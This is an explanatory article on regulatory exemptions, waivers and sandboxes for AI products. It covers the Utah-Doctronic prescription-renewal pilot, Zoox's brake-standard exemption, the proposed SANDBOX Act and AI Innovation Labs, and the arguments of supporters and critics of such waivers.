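# Exemptions and regulatory sandboxes for AI systems that do not meet existing safety rules

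## What an exemption or a sandbox is, and where AI systems fail existing rules

Safety regulation works mostly through rules that legislators and agencies fix in advance. A person needs a licence to prescribe drugs, and a car needs certain equipment before anyone can sell it. Regulators in many fields can grant an exemption, or waiver, which is a decision that a named rule will not apply to a named firm or product, usually for a limited time and on conditions. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which firms test new products on real users under a regulator's supervision, with or without relief from rules. Both are older than modern AI, but they now matter for it because AI systems do jobs that lawmakers expected people to do, and the rules for those jobs often set requirements for the person doing them.

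### Two products that break a rule

In Utah, it is unlawful to practise medicine without a licence, and only a human can hold one. Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, wanted its software to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written, for a fixed list of drugs. Its proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. In the proposal, the company argued that clinicians often renew such prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or by working through a standard set of questions. Software can ask those questions too, but every renewal it authorised would still have broken the law, even if it never made a mistake, because software cannot hold a licence.

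The other case involves a brake pedal. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, the US rule for brakes on light vehicles, is meant to ensure safe braking in normal and emergency driving. But eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, also requires a foot control for the service brakes (those used in ordinary driving) and warning lights in clear view of the driver. Even measuring "stopping distance" requires a pedal or something like it, since the distance is counted from the moment someone applies force to the brake control. The standard dates from 1995, and the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that its drafters assumed a human driver. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so it cannot meet the standard however quickly it stops. Zoox therefore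 needed an exemption, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, granted in July 2026 and which covers parts of eight standards (NHTSA, 2026).

Breaking the rule doesn't show whether either product is safe or dangerous. A regulator can remove the pedal requirement from the brake standard and keep the protection, because engineers can measure stopping distance. NHTSA proposed this in June 2026, saying that stopping distance is the standard's primary safety purpose and that those requirements would still apply to every car. A medical licence is harder to replace because prescribing has no comparable measure. The licence stands in for training and examinations, and it also means there is somebody a board can discipline.

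### Three reasons for failing a rule

Products fail rules for three quite different reasons, and the case for relief gets weaker from one to the next.

Often an AI system fails a rule because the drafters wrote the rule for a human being or an older design. The rule's aim is sound, but the product may serve it in another way, or the aim may not apply at all. When NHTSA proposed changing its standards for windscreen wipers and defrosters, it said that these do not fulfil the same safety need in a car that no person drives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* likewise says that a state rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. An exemption does the public little harm in such cases, provided that somebody checks whether the product serves the rule's aim. Amending the rule is often better. In *Trump's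 Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has finished updating its standards. Until a final rule takes effect, the brake pedal requirement still applies.

In other cases, the evidence does not exist yet. Doctronic supported its application with a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care video and telehealth encounters. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan agreed in 99.2%. These figures are respectable, but they measure a different task from renewing prescriptions. The only way to learn whether software renews prescriptions safely is to let it renew them, which the law forbade. Granting relief in such cases means taking a risk, so its defenders have to explain how the regulator will limit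 the possible harm and collect the results.

For driverless cars, the test itself is missing. When NHTSA exempted Zoox, it noted that it has no performance requirements for a system that replaces the human driver, and no authority to demand a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) explains that the decision therefore depends on things like whether the vehicle stops as short as a car with a pedal, not on the overall safety of the driving software. NHTSA did question Zoox about the software and attached an oversight condition to the exemption, but it had no standard for judging the answers. It is now writing the first standards with an industry standards body, over about three years. Cathy Chase, president of the group Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that regulators seem to favour mass deployment of driverless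 cars while "there's no evidence yet that they're safe."

The hardest case is a product that does not provide the protection a rule is meant to secure, such as a robotaxi that needs more road to stop or renewal software that misses a dangerous combination of drugs. Relief from the rule then exposes people to extra risk. For exemptions on the ground that Zoox used, US vehicle law guards against this with an equivalence test, which requires the exempted product to be at least as safe as one that meets the rule. However, the test compares *overall* safety, so a car could in principle be weaker under one standard and make up for it under another.

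Real applications mix the three. The Utah agreement sets aside the licensing rule, which presupposes a human. It also releases Doctronic's software from a duty in the state's telehealth law to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. A computer can keep records, so the argument for setting aside the licensing rule cannot justify lifting this duty. Anyone judging an exemption therefore has to go through it rule by rule.

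### The legal routes

A regulator has four main ways to allow a non-compliant product, and the differences between them matter a good deal to anyone the product injures.

| Route | What it is | Does the rule still bind? | Who decides? | Can an injured person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption or waiver | A decision that a named rule will not apply to a named firm or product | No, for that product and period | The regulator, under a power from the legislature | Usually, though not easily for breach of the waived rule |
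| Enforcement discretion | A regulator's choice not to act against a breach | Yes | The agency that enforces the rule | Yes |
| Conditional approval | Permission to sell on incomplete evidence, on condition that the firm supplies the rest later | Yes, with part of the proof postponed | The body that approves the product | Generally yes |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised programme of tests on real users | Only the relief inside the programme, if any, changes this | The regulator that runs it | Generally yes, subject to the same relief |

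Legislatures usually limit the power to waive rules. NHTSA may exempt a vehicle only on one of four statutory grounds, and must also find the exemption consistent with the public interest and the aims of the vehicle-safety law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, described its test in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015). It can waive a rule only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would fail to achieve the rule's purpose, and only if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. The purpose condition fits the brake pedal case. "Unduly burdensome" is looser, since a rule can achieve its purpose and still cost a firm a lot. The FCA also warned that a waiver might hamper claims for breach of statutory duty, because the waived rule would not apply. Customers could still allege negligence or misrepresentation.

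Under enforcement discretion, the conduct stays unlawful but the regulator agrees not to act against it. The FCA planned a cautious form of this. It would issue letters promising no enforcement action where it was reasonably satisfied that a test broke no requirement, and it stressed that the letters would not limit a firm's liability to its customers. Utah goes further. Its licensing division agreed not to act against conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The state's AI office cannot grant this alone, because the head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. Patients keep every legal remedy against the company.

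Utah's AI office tells the public that a licensed physician's name goes on every refill and that the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the division also agrees not to enforce several unprofessional-conduct provisions against a clinician who relies on the software and whose only role is to be the named prescriber. The patient can still go to court, but the clinician no longer faces the threat of professional discipline for that act, which is much of the reason for having a licensed name on a prescription.

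Conditional approval is used mainly in medicine. The closest equivalent in the FCA's plan was restricted authorisation, a licence limited to the test. The FCA would lift the restrictions once the firm could meet the full requirements. Customers would keep access to the financial ombudsman and the compensation scheme if these covered the activity.

A sandbox may include any of these kinds of relief, or none. The French data protection authority uses its sandbox to give advice, for instance on how an AI tool for jobseekers should limit the personal data that people type into it (Future of Privacy Forum, *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*). In the European Union's AI sandboxes, providers remain liable for real-world tests, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). Relief also covers only the rules of the jurisdiction that grants it.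 The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a waiver from Utah does not protect a firm from liability under Californian or federal law.

### The usual conditions, and the worry about capture

Relief from a rule nearly always comes with conditions. One is a cap on the number of units, users, cases or places an exemption covers. Zoox may deploy up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, and the FCA said at the outset that sandbox tests had to stay small enough not to endanger the financial system. If the product is less safe than expected, a cap limits how many people it can hurt, but it doesn't reduce the risk to each person exposed.

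A data-sharing condition is a duty to report results, complaints and incidents to the regulator, and sometimes to the public, in return for relief. Doctronic must send Utah a monthly report that includes how many renewals its software accepted and refused, and how often reviewing physicians agreed with it. The purpose is regulatory learning, which is what a regulator finds out from a trial that helps it decide whether to keep, change or drop a rule. The public may see much less than the regulator does. Zoox asked for confidential treatment of parts of its application, so the public docket holds redacted versions (Federal Register, 2026).

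A sunset clause sets a date on which an exemption or a whole programme ends unless somebody renews it. Zoox's exemption runs until 31 July 2028, and Doctronic's first term was 12 months from October 2025. How firm the date is depends on the renewal terms, which are not always clear. The signed Doctronic agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office's question-and-answer page lists up to two extensions. Some regulators add a phase gate, a result that the firm must reach before human oversight loosens or the deployment grows. In Utah's refill pilots, until the software meets agreed benchmarks, a physician reviews each refill before it reaches the pharmacist.

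Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it oversees rather than the public. It can happen without bribery. A regulator that grants exemptions negotiates terms with the applicant, relies on the applicant's data, and may also be required to help the industry grow. Utah's AI office, for example, aims both to foster innovation and to protect the public. Having both objectives is far from proof of capture, but it is a reason to look for it. According to a summary by Buscemi and colleagues, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recommends involving consumers and civil society in sandboxes, partly because of the risk of capture.

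### From British finance to AI

The regulatory sandbox began as a way to help an industry. In 2014 the British finance minister asked the government's chief scientific adviser how to realise the economic potential of financial technology, and the adviser's report recommended, among other things, a regulatory sandbox. The minister took up the idea in the March 2015 Budget and gave the FCA the job of creating one, according to the government case study *Science advice driving innovation* (2025). The FCA published its design that November, describing a "safe space" for testing without all the normal regulatory consequences, and launched the programme in 2016. In the first year, 41 of 146 applications went on to testing. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain soon set up their own, and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had a sandbox. Utah set up the first American sandbox for AI under a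 2024 law, and the EU's AI Act, passed the same year, required every member state to have at least one running by August 2026. A 2025 count by the Datasphere Initiative, cited by the Future of Privacy Forum, found over 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology, including 31 national ones focused on AI.

### Four positions and five questions

People hold four main positions on regulatory relief for AI. Some would let firms apply for a waiver from any rule; Utah's sandbox is already open to any AI product that runs into a state rule. Others would waive no safety rule for AI. A third group would exempt one product at a time, on proof that it is as safe as a compliant product, and a fourth would let firms test under supervision while every rule stays in force. They disagree mainly on whether relief brings benefits, how much a cap can limit harm while still letting the regulator learn something,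 whether the data reach the public, whether temporary permissions end, and whether the regulators who grant them come to serve the firms that request them. There is evidence on all five questions from finance, medicine and transport.

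## The case for letting firms apply for waivers from any rule

NHTSA could exempt Zoox's robotaxi because Congress had given the agency the power to exempt vehicles. Other agencies have wider or narrower powers, or none that fits, and a firm whose product breaks the rules of three agencies must persuade each of them. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants firms to be able to apply to a single office instead. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let a firm ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for relief from almost any federal rule that stands in the way of an AI product. *Chair Cruz Introduces "Sandbox" Bill/AI Framework*, a note by the law firm Akin, describes the aim as letting developers launch new technology "without being held back by outdated or inflexible federal rules." Michael Kratsios, who would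 run the programme as OSTP's director, also argues that federal rules hold AI back, and in September 2025 his office asked the public to identify such rules. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, and several industry groups are on the same side.

### Why one office, and why any rule

Supporters point to rules like the one on brake pedals, which assume a human operator. They expect a great many other federal rules to make the same assumption, but no official has a list of them, and firms discover them when the rules block their plans. A programme limited to rules that legislators had already identified would leave out most of them, so supporters want firms to be able to request a waiver from any rule.

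Supporters of waivers also want an office that can overrule the agencies, because they think officials have an incentive to be too cautious. If an official approves a product that kills somebody, the victim can be named and there will probably be a congressional hearing, but if the official holds back a product that would have prevented a hundred deaths, nobody can identify the people it would have saved, and the official's career is safe. Economists have made this complaint about drug regulation for decades. If it is right, an agency left to itself will refuse too much even when its staff are honest and competent, and somebody outside has to push the other way.

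Delay does lead to more deaths if the delayed product is better than what people use in the meantime. The best-known estimate, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios the early policy saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades. On a smaller scale, a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for a clinician to approve a routine renewal is worse off because of the licensing rule, and the harm won't appear in any incident report.

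This argument depends heavily on that 10%, though, because Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would already be safer than people when they went on sale. If the cars are less safe, each year of delay saves lives. The harm from delay is a strong reason to find out quickly whether a product is safer and to allow it once it is, but a weak reason to allow a product whose safety nobody has measured.

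Supporters reply that regulators can measure some products, like Doctronic's software, only in use, and that the same is true of rules. An agency cannot observe what would happen without a rule while everyone must obey it. Waivers let the agency watch a few firms operate without the rule, and if nothing goes wrong, Congress can repeal it for everyone. Repeal would also help with the common complaint that exemptions go to firms with good lawyers, because it would free small competitors from the rule too.

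### The SANDBOX Act, step by step

The US Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would give OSTP's director a year to set up a waiver programme. Anyone under federal jurisdiction could apply if they have a US business or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. A product, "business model or production method" would qualify if it uses or contains an AI system "in whole or in part", so the link to AI could be slight. Waivers could cover agency rules, including those that Congress ordered an agency to write, and related guidance, bulletins and FAQs, but not statutes or state law. The bill could have helped Zoox with the federal brake pedal rule, but not Doctronic, whose obstacle was Utah's licensing law.

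A firm's application must name each rule it wants waived, explain why it needs the waiver and for how long, and list the agencies involved. It must also disclose criminal convictions among the firm's directors and senior managers. It must describe at least one of five benefits: a gain for consumers, more efficient operations for the firm, wider economic opportunity, jobs, or the further development of AI. Finally, it must set out the foreseeable risks, how the firm will reduce them, and why the benefits outweigh them.

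The U.S. Senate text defines those risks rather narrowly. A health and safety risk is one "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on health, and economic damage means "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. An unlikely disaster arguably falls outside the first definition, and a loan wrongly refused by a credit model arguably falls outside the second.

OSTP has 14 days to pass the application to every agency whose rules are at issue. Each agency then has 90 days, with one possible extension of 30, to consult industry and technical experts and decide whether to waive its own rules. Refusing takes more work than approving, because an agency that refuses must explain how the waiver could cause harm and how likely that is, why it could not approve part of the request or fix it, and what information it relied on.

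According to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*, the director may presume that the agency has no objection if it neither decides nor seeks an extension. This puts the incentive argument into practice, because ignoring an application is normally the easiest option for a cautious agency, and here it would amount to consent. However, an agency may also not respond because it is short of staff, and the waiver could then go ahead without anyone who knows the rule having read the request.

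A refused applicant can appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns. If the director decides it does, the waiver is granted despite the agency's objection. The director can also apply for any waiver they think would advance AI in the United States. If an agency refuses one of these applications, the director writes a statement in reply, and the bill names nobody else to judge that reply. Once granted, a waiver the director applied for is open to anyone who signs an agreement and meets the director's conditions, which comes close to suspending the rule for a whole industry.

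Courts are the remaining check. Steptoe, another law firm, expects in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* that applicants and their competitors will have plenty of room to litigate. The bill lists the decisions that courts may review, but it is not clear that the list includes a director's reversal of an agency.

A waiver lasts two years and can be renewed up to a total of ten. It doesn't take effect until the firm signs an agreement with the director and the agency head, which lists the waived rules and the steps the firm will take against the risks. If everyone uses all the time allowed and nobody asks for an extension, the firm has the agreement 149 days after applying. If the agency refuses and the director reverses that decision, the process would take another 60 days, plus the time the firm takes to write its appeal.

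The waiver lasts two years and the firm can renew it four times. The bill's full text, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the director to grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm has broken the agreement and cannot put things right. The agency that wrote the rule has no formal say at this stage. The director can revoke a waiver only for a breach of the agreement, after giving the firm at least 30 days to correct it. Steptoe counts this in the bill's favour because it gives applicants some certainty, which is probably good for investors. But if a product turns out to be dangerous while the firm is complying with the agreement, the director has no express power to end the waiver early unless the agreement includes a condition for stopping it. Any cap on users would also have to be written into the agreement, because the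 bill speaks of offering products "on a limited basis" but sets no number and doesn't require the firm to propose one.

**Harm and liability.** If a consumer is harmed, the firm must notify the director and the relevant agencies within 72 hours. This deadline is tight because it runs from the incident, not from when the firm finds out. The requirement refers to harm to "a consumer", which fits a robotaxi's passenger better than a pedestrian in its path. The firm also files three reports in the first two years, giving the number of consumers, any adverse incidents and any unexpected risks.

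While the firm keeps to its agreement, the government cannot prosecute or fine it for breaking a waived rule. Customers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or for an equitable remedy such as a court order. The firm must tell them so on a public website, and warn them if the product is being tested and may not work as intended. But the bill does not expressly protect claims for the fixed sums that some consumer laws award because the loss is hard to prove.

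Every year the director would send Congress a "special message" listing rules to amend or repeal because firms had operated safely without them. The message would include how often agencies had waived each rule, and which waiver requests they had refused and why. It would also list any rule the director thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason", even if no firm had tried operating without it.

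Any member of Congress could then introduce a joint resolution to carry out some or all of the list. A House committee would have ten legislative days to report the resolution before losing control of it, and the House would debate it for two hours. In the Senate, opponents could not filibuster the motion to take it up, though the bill sets no time limit for debate on the resolution itself. Congress would have 60 legislative days to finish. The programme would end 12 years after it opened.

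As of December 2026, Cruz's bill is not law. It went to the Commerce Committee when he introduced it, and PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*, a bill tracker, still listed it there in mid-2026. No vote has come to light since, and the bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Another pending Senate bill, S. 3998, would allow waivers from agency rules in general, not only for AI.

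*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, attacked the act in September as a mechanism for broad deregulation. Some supporters of sandboxes also have doubts about the act. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) argues that the country needs a better-designed AI sandbox and should learn from programmes abroad.

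### AI labs for banks, and schemes in Texas, Delaware and Britain

A narrower version reached a vote on the Senate floor. Section 10509 of the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act*, a bill mostly about cryptocurrency, would make six financial regulators each run an "AI Innovation Lab". The official summary, the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), lists them as the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the regulators of credit unions and of housing finance. Senate Republicans added the labs in July 2026 when they merged two committee drafts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). A year earlier, Representative French Hill had proposed labs for experiments "without expectation of enforcement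 actions" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025).

| | SANDBOX Act | AI Innovation Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone under federal jurisdiction with a US business, or plans for one | Firms that one of the six regulators already oversees |
| Who decides | Each agency for its own rules, but OSTP's director can reverse a refusal | The firm's regulator, jointly with any other whose rule is at issue |
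| What the firm offers in place of the rule | Steps to reduce the risks it lists | Another way of complying with the rule |
| If the regulator doesn't answer | After 90 days, or 120 with an extension, the director may presume no objection | After 240 days, including an extension, approval is automatic |
| Limits on size | None required | The firm must propose limits on size, scope and growth |
| Length | Two years, renewable to ten | At least one year, with extensions under each regulator's rules |
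| Annual report to Congress | Names each firm | May not name any firm |

The row about what the firm offers matters most. A bank in one of these labs would have to explain how it will comply by another method, and its regulator could still enforce the rule in that form. The regulator could also still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking practice. Unlike the SANDBOX Act, the U.S. Senate text lets an agency ask a court to stop an active project that presents an immediate danger to consumers. That power is in the clause about refused applications, however, so it isn't certain that it covers approved ones. The regulator must also approve any application that more likely than not meets the requirements, and an application is approved automatically if the regulator runs out of time.

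In July 2026 a coalition of 78 groups asked Senate leaders to drop the labs from the crypto bill, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026). The bill failed to advance on 15 September, with 49 votes in favour of the 60 it needed and 50 against, as CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported. In December Patrick Witt, a former White House crypto adviser, put the odds of reviving parts of it below 50%, according to Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt* (2026). The parts that might return as separate bills concern which agency oversees digital assets, so there is no obvious bill in which to include the labs.

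Texas, like Utah, has a programme, under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can let firms test AI systems for up to 36 months without the licences that state law would otherwise require, and the attorney general cannot pursue them for breaking a waived rule during that time. Firms report every quarter. They cannot get waivers from the Act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI systems meant to encourage self-harm. In July 2025 Delaware's legislature directed the state's AI commission to work with the Secretary of State on a narrower sandbox for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own.

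The British government's proposed AI Growth Lab comes closest to Cruz's ambition, because it would cover several sectors. Ministers announced it in October 2025, with healthcare, transport, professional services and advanced manufacturing as candidates, and asked for views on whether the government or individual regulators should run it. They also suggested that some protections, including fundamental rights, should never be open to change. The SANDBOX Act sets no such limits. Firms can apply for a waiver from any federal rule, and agencies have to defend their rules case by case.

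### What supporters would have to show

A programme like this does more good than harm only if the rules it waives cost more than their protection is worth. The brake pedal requirement is a good example of such a rule, and there are surely others. But firms choose which rules to seek waivers from, and they choose the ones that cost them money. A rule can be expensive because it is obsolete or because it makes a firm pay for a protection it would rather not provide, and applications to waive the two kinds of rule could look much the same. The SANDBOX Act's test doesn't separate them very well, because it counts making the applicant's business more efficient as a benefit, and dropping a costly protection does that. The agency has 90 days to spot the difference, and its decision can be appealed to an office whose task under the bill is to encourage AI.

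The safeguards also have to provide the protection that the waived rule would have provided. The mitigation steps in the agreement could do that, if an agency negotiates them well. Most of the other safeguards apply after something has gone wrong, which may be enough for some products. A robotaxi that brakes too late leaves a damaged car, a police report and a company to sue. But a lending model that turns down sound borrowers from one neighbourhood harms people who don't know why they were refused and would struggle to prove what they lost, so the 72-hour notice may never go out.

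Rules against rare disasters are an even harder case, because a disaster is unlikely in any two-year period whether or not the rule works. The director could still cite two years without one as a reason for repeal. Supporters could respond by comparing firms under a waiver with similar firms that still follow the rule. The bill doesn't require this comparison, so the regulator would get one only if someone wrote it into the agreement.

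## The case against waiving safety rules for AI

Many consumer, labour and civil rights groups want safety rules to keep applying to AI products until the rules are changed for everyone. Unlike supporters of waivers, they don't trust officials to tell obsolete rules from ones that are merely expensive to follow. They have made this case mostly in press statements and short letters to Congress, which rely heavily on slogans but have serious arguments behind them.

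Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published the first statement, *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, on the day Cruz introduced his bill. That December, the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, sent congressional leaders a letter that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, also signed. The AI labs for banks drew a second wave of opposition, partly because that proposal had advanced further. The House Financial Services Committee approved its version on 24 June 2026, according to *AI Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026), a brief from Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. In July, 78 groups objected, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI Now Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Those three wrote again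 just before the Senate vote in September, according to the Center's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026).

### Risk without consent

Public Citizen warns that the SANDBOX Act would treat Americans as "test subjects." Jina John of the ACLU (2026) accepts that companies should be free to do basic research on AI, but argues that they should not use people as "guinea pigs" in experiments that break laws meant to protect them.

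A safety rule protects anyone the product can hurt, whether or not they bought it. If a regulator waives the rule and the product turns out worse than a compliant one, those people bear the extra risk while the firm earns the revenue. A medical researcher normally has to ask people before putting them at risk, but a firm with a waiver doesn't, and often there is nobody it could ask. A robotaxi passenger chooses to get in, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it has no say. The groups that signed the July letter, which Americans for Financial Reform published, worry about banks whose AI models understate their own risks. If such a bank fails, the harm can spread even further, with losses reaching people who never dealt with it.

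Supporters answer that the public would know about the test. The bill does require a public warning, and AGORA's copy also requires the firm to publish the contact details of a federal office that takes complaints. But a notice on a website informs only the people who look for it, and people can read a warning without agreeing to the risk.

Cruz's other answer, reported in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, is that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." That can't be true of the waived rules, because a waiver would be pointless if the government could still enforce them. All other law still applies, including the right to sue for actual damages. The July signatories exaggerate in the other direction when they warn of "effective impunity" in the AI labs, because a regulator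 could still act against fraud and enforce whatever alternative to the waived rules the firm had promised.

The right to sue rests on the text of the SANDBOX Act, but it is less useful if the waived rule would have given the victim their evidence. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the US Chamber of Commerce recommended relaxing the requirement that lenders explain why they refused somebody credit, because some AI models are hard to interpret. The SANDBOX Act couldn't remove that duty altogether, since it is also in a statute, but it could remove the detailed regulations on how lenders must carry it out. An applicant who gets a vaguer explanation has less evidence for a lawsuit. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has a similar weakness, because a patient who sued might need the medical records that the software no longer has to keep.

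Rules also hurt people who never agreed to them, such as a patient who runs out of tablets because only a human may renew a prescription. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concedes that regulation has done little to slow consumer AI, but argues that it has slowed AI in healthcare, transport and finance. It says California's permits for testing driverless cars helped bring about today's autonomous vehicles. The July signatories reply that financial firms already use AI legally in customer service, lending, trading and risk management.

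The Cato example doesn't obviously favour waivers. California's legislature called for rules on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and the state's motor vehicle department then wrote public regulations for testing them. That process is much closer to what the critics want than to a waiver application decided in 90 days.

Still, the reply weakens the consent argument. If keeping a rule and waiving it both put people at risk without asking them, consent can't decide between the two, and what matters is the size of each risk and how openly officials made the choice. The objection has almost no force against waiving the brake pedal requirement for a car with no driver, but it has a great deal against waiving rules for lending software that nobody has tested on real borrowers.

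In *From Principles to Policy*, testimony to Congress for Public Citizen, Branch (2025) cited a Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Supporters of waivers, such as Cruz, could also agree with that statement, so the poll is weak evidence of what Americans think about waivers.

### Who decides, and what happens when nobody does

Critics argue that the people who can judge whether a product still serves a rule's purpose mostly work at the agency that wrote the rule. NHTSA employs engineers who understand stopping distances. OSTP advises the president on science and technology and regulates no products, yet under the bill its director could reverse NHTSA's refusal to grant a waiver. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards says this "strips away expertise and institutional safeguards." Some critics of the bill support sandboxes. The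 National Taxpayers Union's *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* also objects that the bill centralises authority in the White House and allows waivers that are too broad and too long.

Supporters can correctly point out that the bill sends applications to the agency first and lets it object. If the agency refuses but names changes that would satisfy it, the applicant has 60 days to revise the application, and the agency has up to 60 more to review it again. The agency's head must also sign the final agreement. The bill has no provision for an agency head who loses an appeal and then won't sign, which might give the agency some leverage, though the president can dismiss most agency heads.

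Once a refusal reaches the director, however, the protection depends on the director's judgement, and nothing requires the director to consult anyone who knows the product. The director may also have helped the firm with its application, such as by identifying rules it could ask to have waived. AGORA's copy lists four purposes for the programme: developing AI products, expanding economic opportunities, creating jobs and creating opportunities for innovation. The list doesn't include safety or finding out which rules work.

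James Goodwin's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* gives a reason not to extend that trust. Goodwin is policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours strong regulation. He describes how Trump administration officials set up an email address so that industrial plants could request exemptions from limits on toxic air pollution. He thought that under the law officials were meant to wait for requests, not solicit them. Supporters could answer that agencies tend to be cautious. That is a fair reason to have somebody outside the agency review its refusals, but a weaker reason to choose an office whose stated purposes all favour less caution.

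**Approval by silence.** When nobody yet knows whether a product is safe, the firm ordinarily bears the burden of that uncertainty, because it can't sell until it complies. Under the SANDBOX Act, if an agency misses its deadline, the director presumes that it has no objection, which shifts the burden to the public. Public Citizen calls these approvals automatic, but the director could still decline to go ahead. The charge fits the AI labs better, because an application there would succeed if the regulator ran out of time. Americans for Financial Reform calls this a rubber stamp and complains that regulators would judge projects by vague guidelines instead of standards.

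Supporters make a sound case for a deadline on waiver requests, but a missed deadline doesn't have to mean approval. Congress could treat it as a refusal that the firm can take straight to court, which would also penalize the agency for stalling.

The bill's drafting has a worse problem. The firm's agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks listed in the agency's record of its decision, and the warning to consumers draws on the same record. If the agency never answers, there is no record, so the products that nobody at the agency has examined could have the weakest agreements and the vaguest warnings. The director could, and perhaps would, insist on proper terms anyway, but the bill doesn't require it.

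### How far "AI" reaches, and what Congress enacted

The Center for American Progress's "Trojan horse" charge is persuasive because requiring applicants to use AI no longer excludes many firms. Using AI in one part of the process meets the requirement, so a food company with an AI camera on its sorting line could presumably ask for relief from an unrelated hygiene rule. It would have to explain why it needs the waiver, but not show that the AI prevents it from complying.

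Supporters would expect the agency to reject such an application, and it probably would. But that reply relies on trust, since the text lets the agency, and then the director, decide how close the connection has to be. Adding one sentence that limits waivers to rules the AI component itself can't meet would address most of the objection. This limit would exclude the vegetable sorter but still allow the robotaxi to qualify.

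The Consumer Federation of America (2026) makes the same complaint about the labs proposal. It says that calling a technology "innovative" doesn't justify an exemption, because every old technology was once new. It also fears that firms would keep their profits and staff numbers low to stay in the programme. Any size limit has that drawback, including the caps that critics of waivers usually ask for.

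The SANDBOX Act would not allow statutes to be waived, so the coalition overstates its breadth in saying that the bill could arguably apply to any law or regulation. But firms could still escape some of what Congress enacted. Much of it directs agencies to write rules, and firms could get those rules waived, leaving little of the statute to enforce.

For example, a vehicle manufacturer that asked OSTP to waive the brake standard would face none of the conditions that Congress attached to NHTSA's exemptions, including the limit on the number of vehicles, unless somebody wrote them into its agreement.

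Supporters can fairly reply that, formally, Congress itself would have authorised the waivers by passing the bill, and that permanently repealing a rule would still take a vote in both chambers and the president's signature. The coalition objects that fast-track procedures would make it too easy to turn a temporary waiver into a permanent repeal. The more serious problem is that, in passing the bill, Congress would give one official power over nearly every federal rule without having considered any of them individually.

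### Changing the rule for everyone

Instead of waiving an outdated rule, an agency can change it openly. It publishes a proposal with its reasons, invites comments from anyone, and must respond to the important ones before issuing a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. The new rule applies to every firm, so a small company doesn't need its own waiver, and the people exposed to the product can object before anything changes. Under the SANDBOX Act, the public could comment on the general criteria for reviewing applications, but the bill doesn't provide for comments on individual applications. Agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts, but the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards points out that they would have no duty to consult the people at risk.

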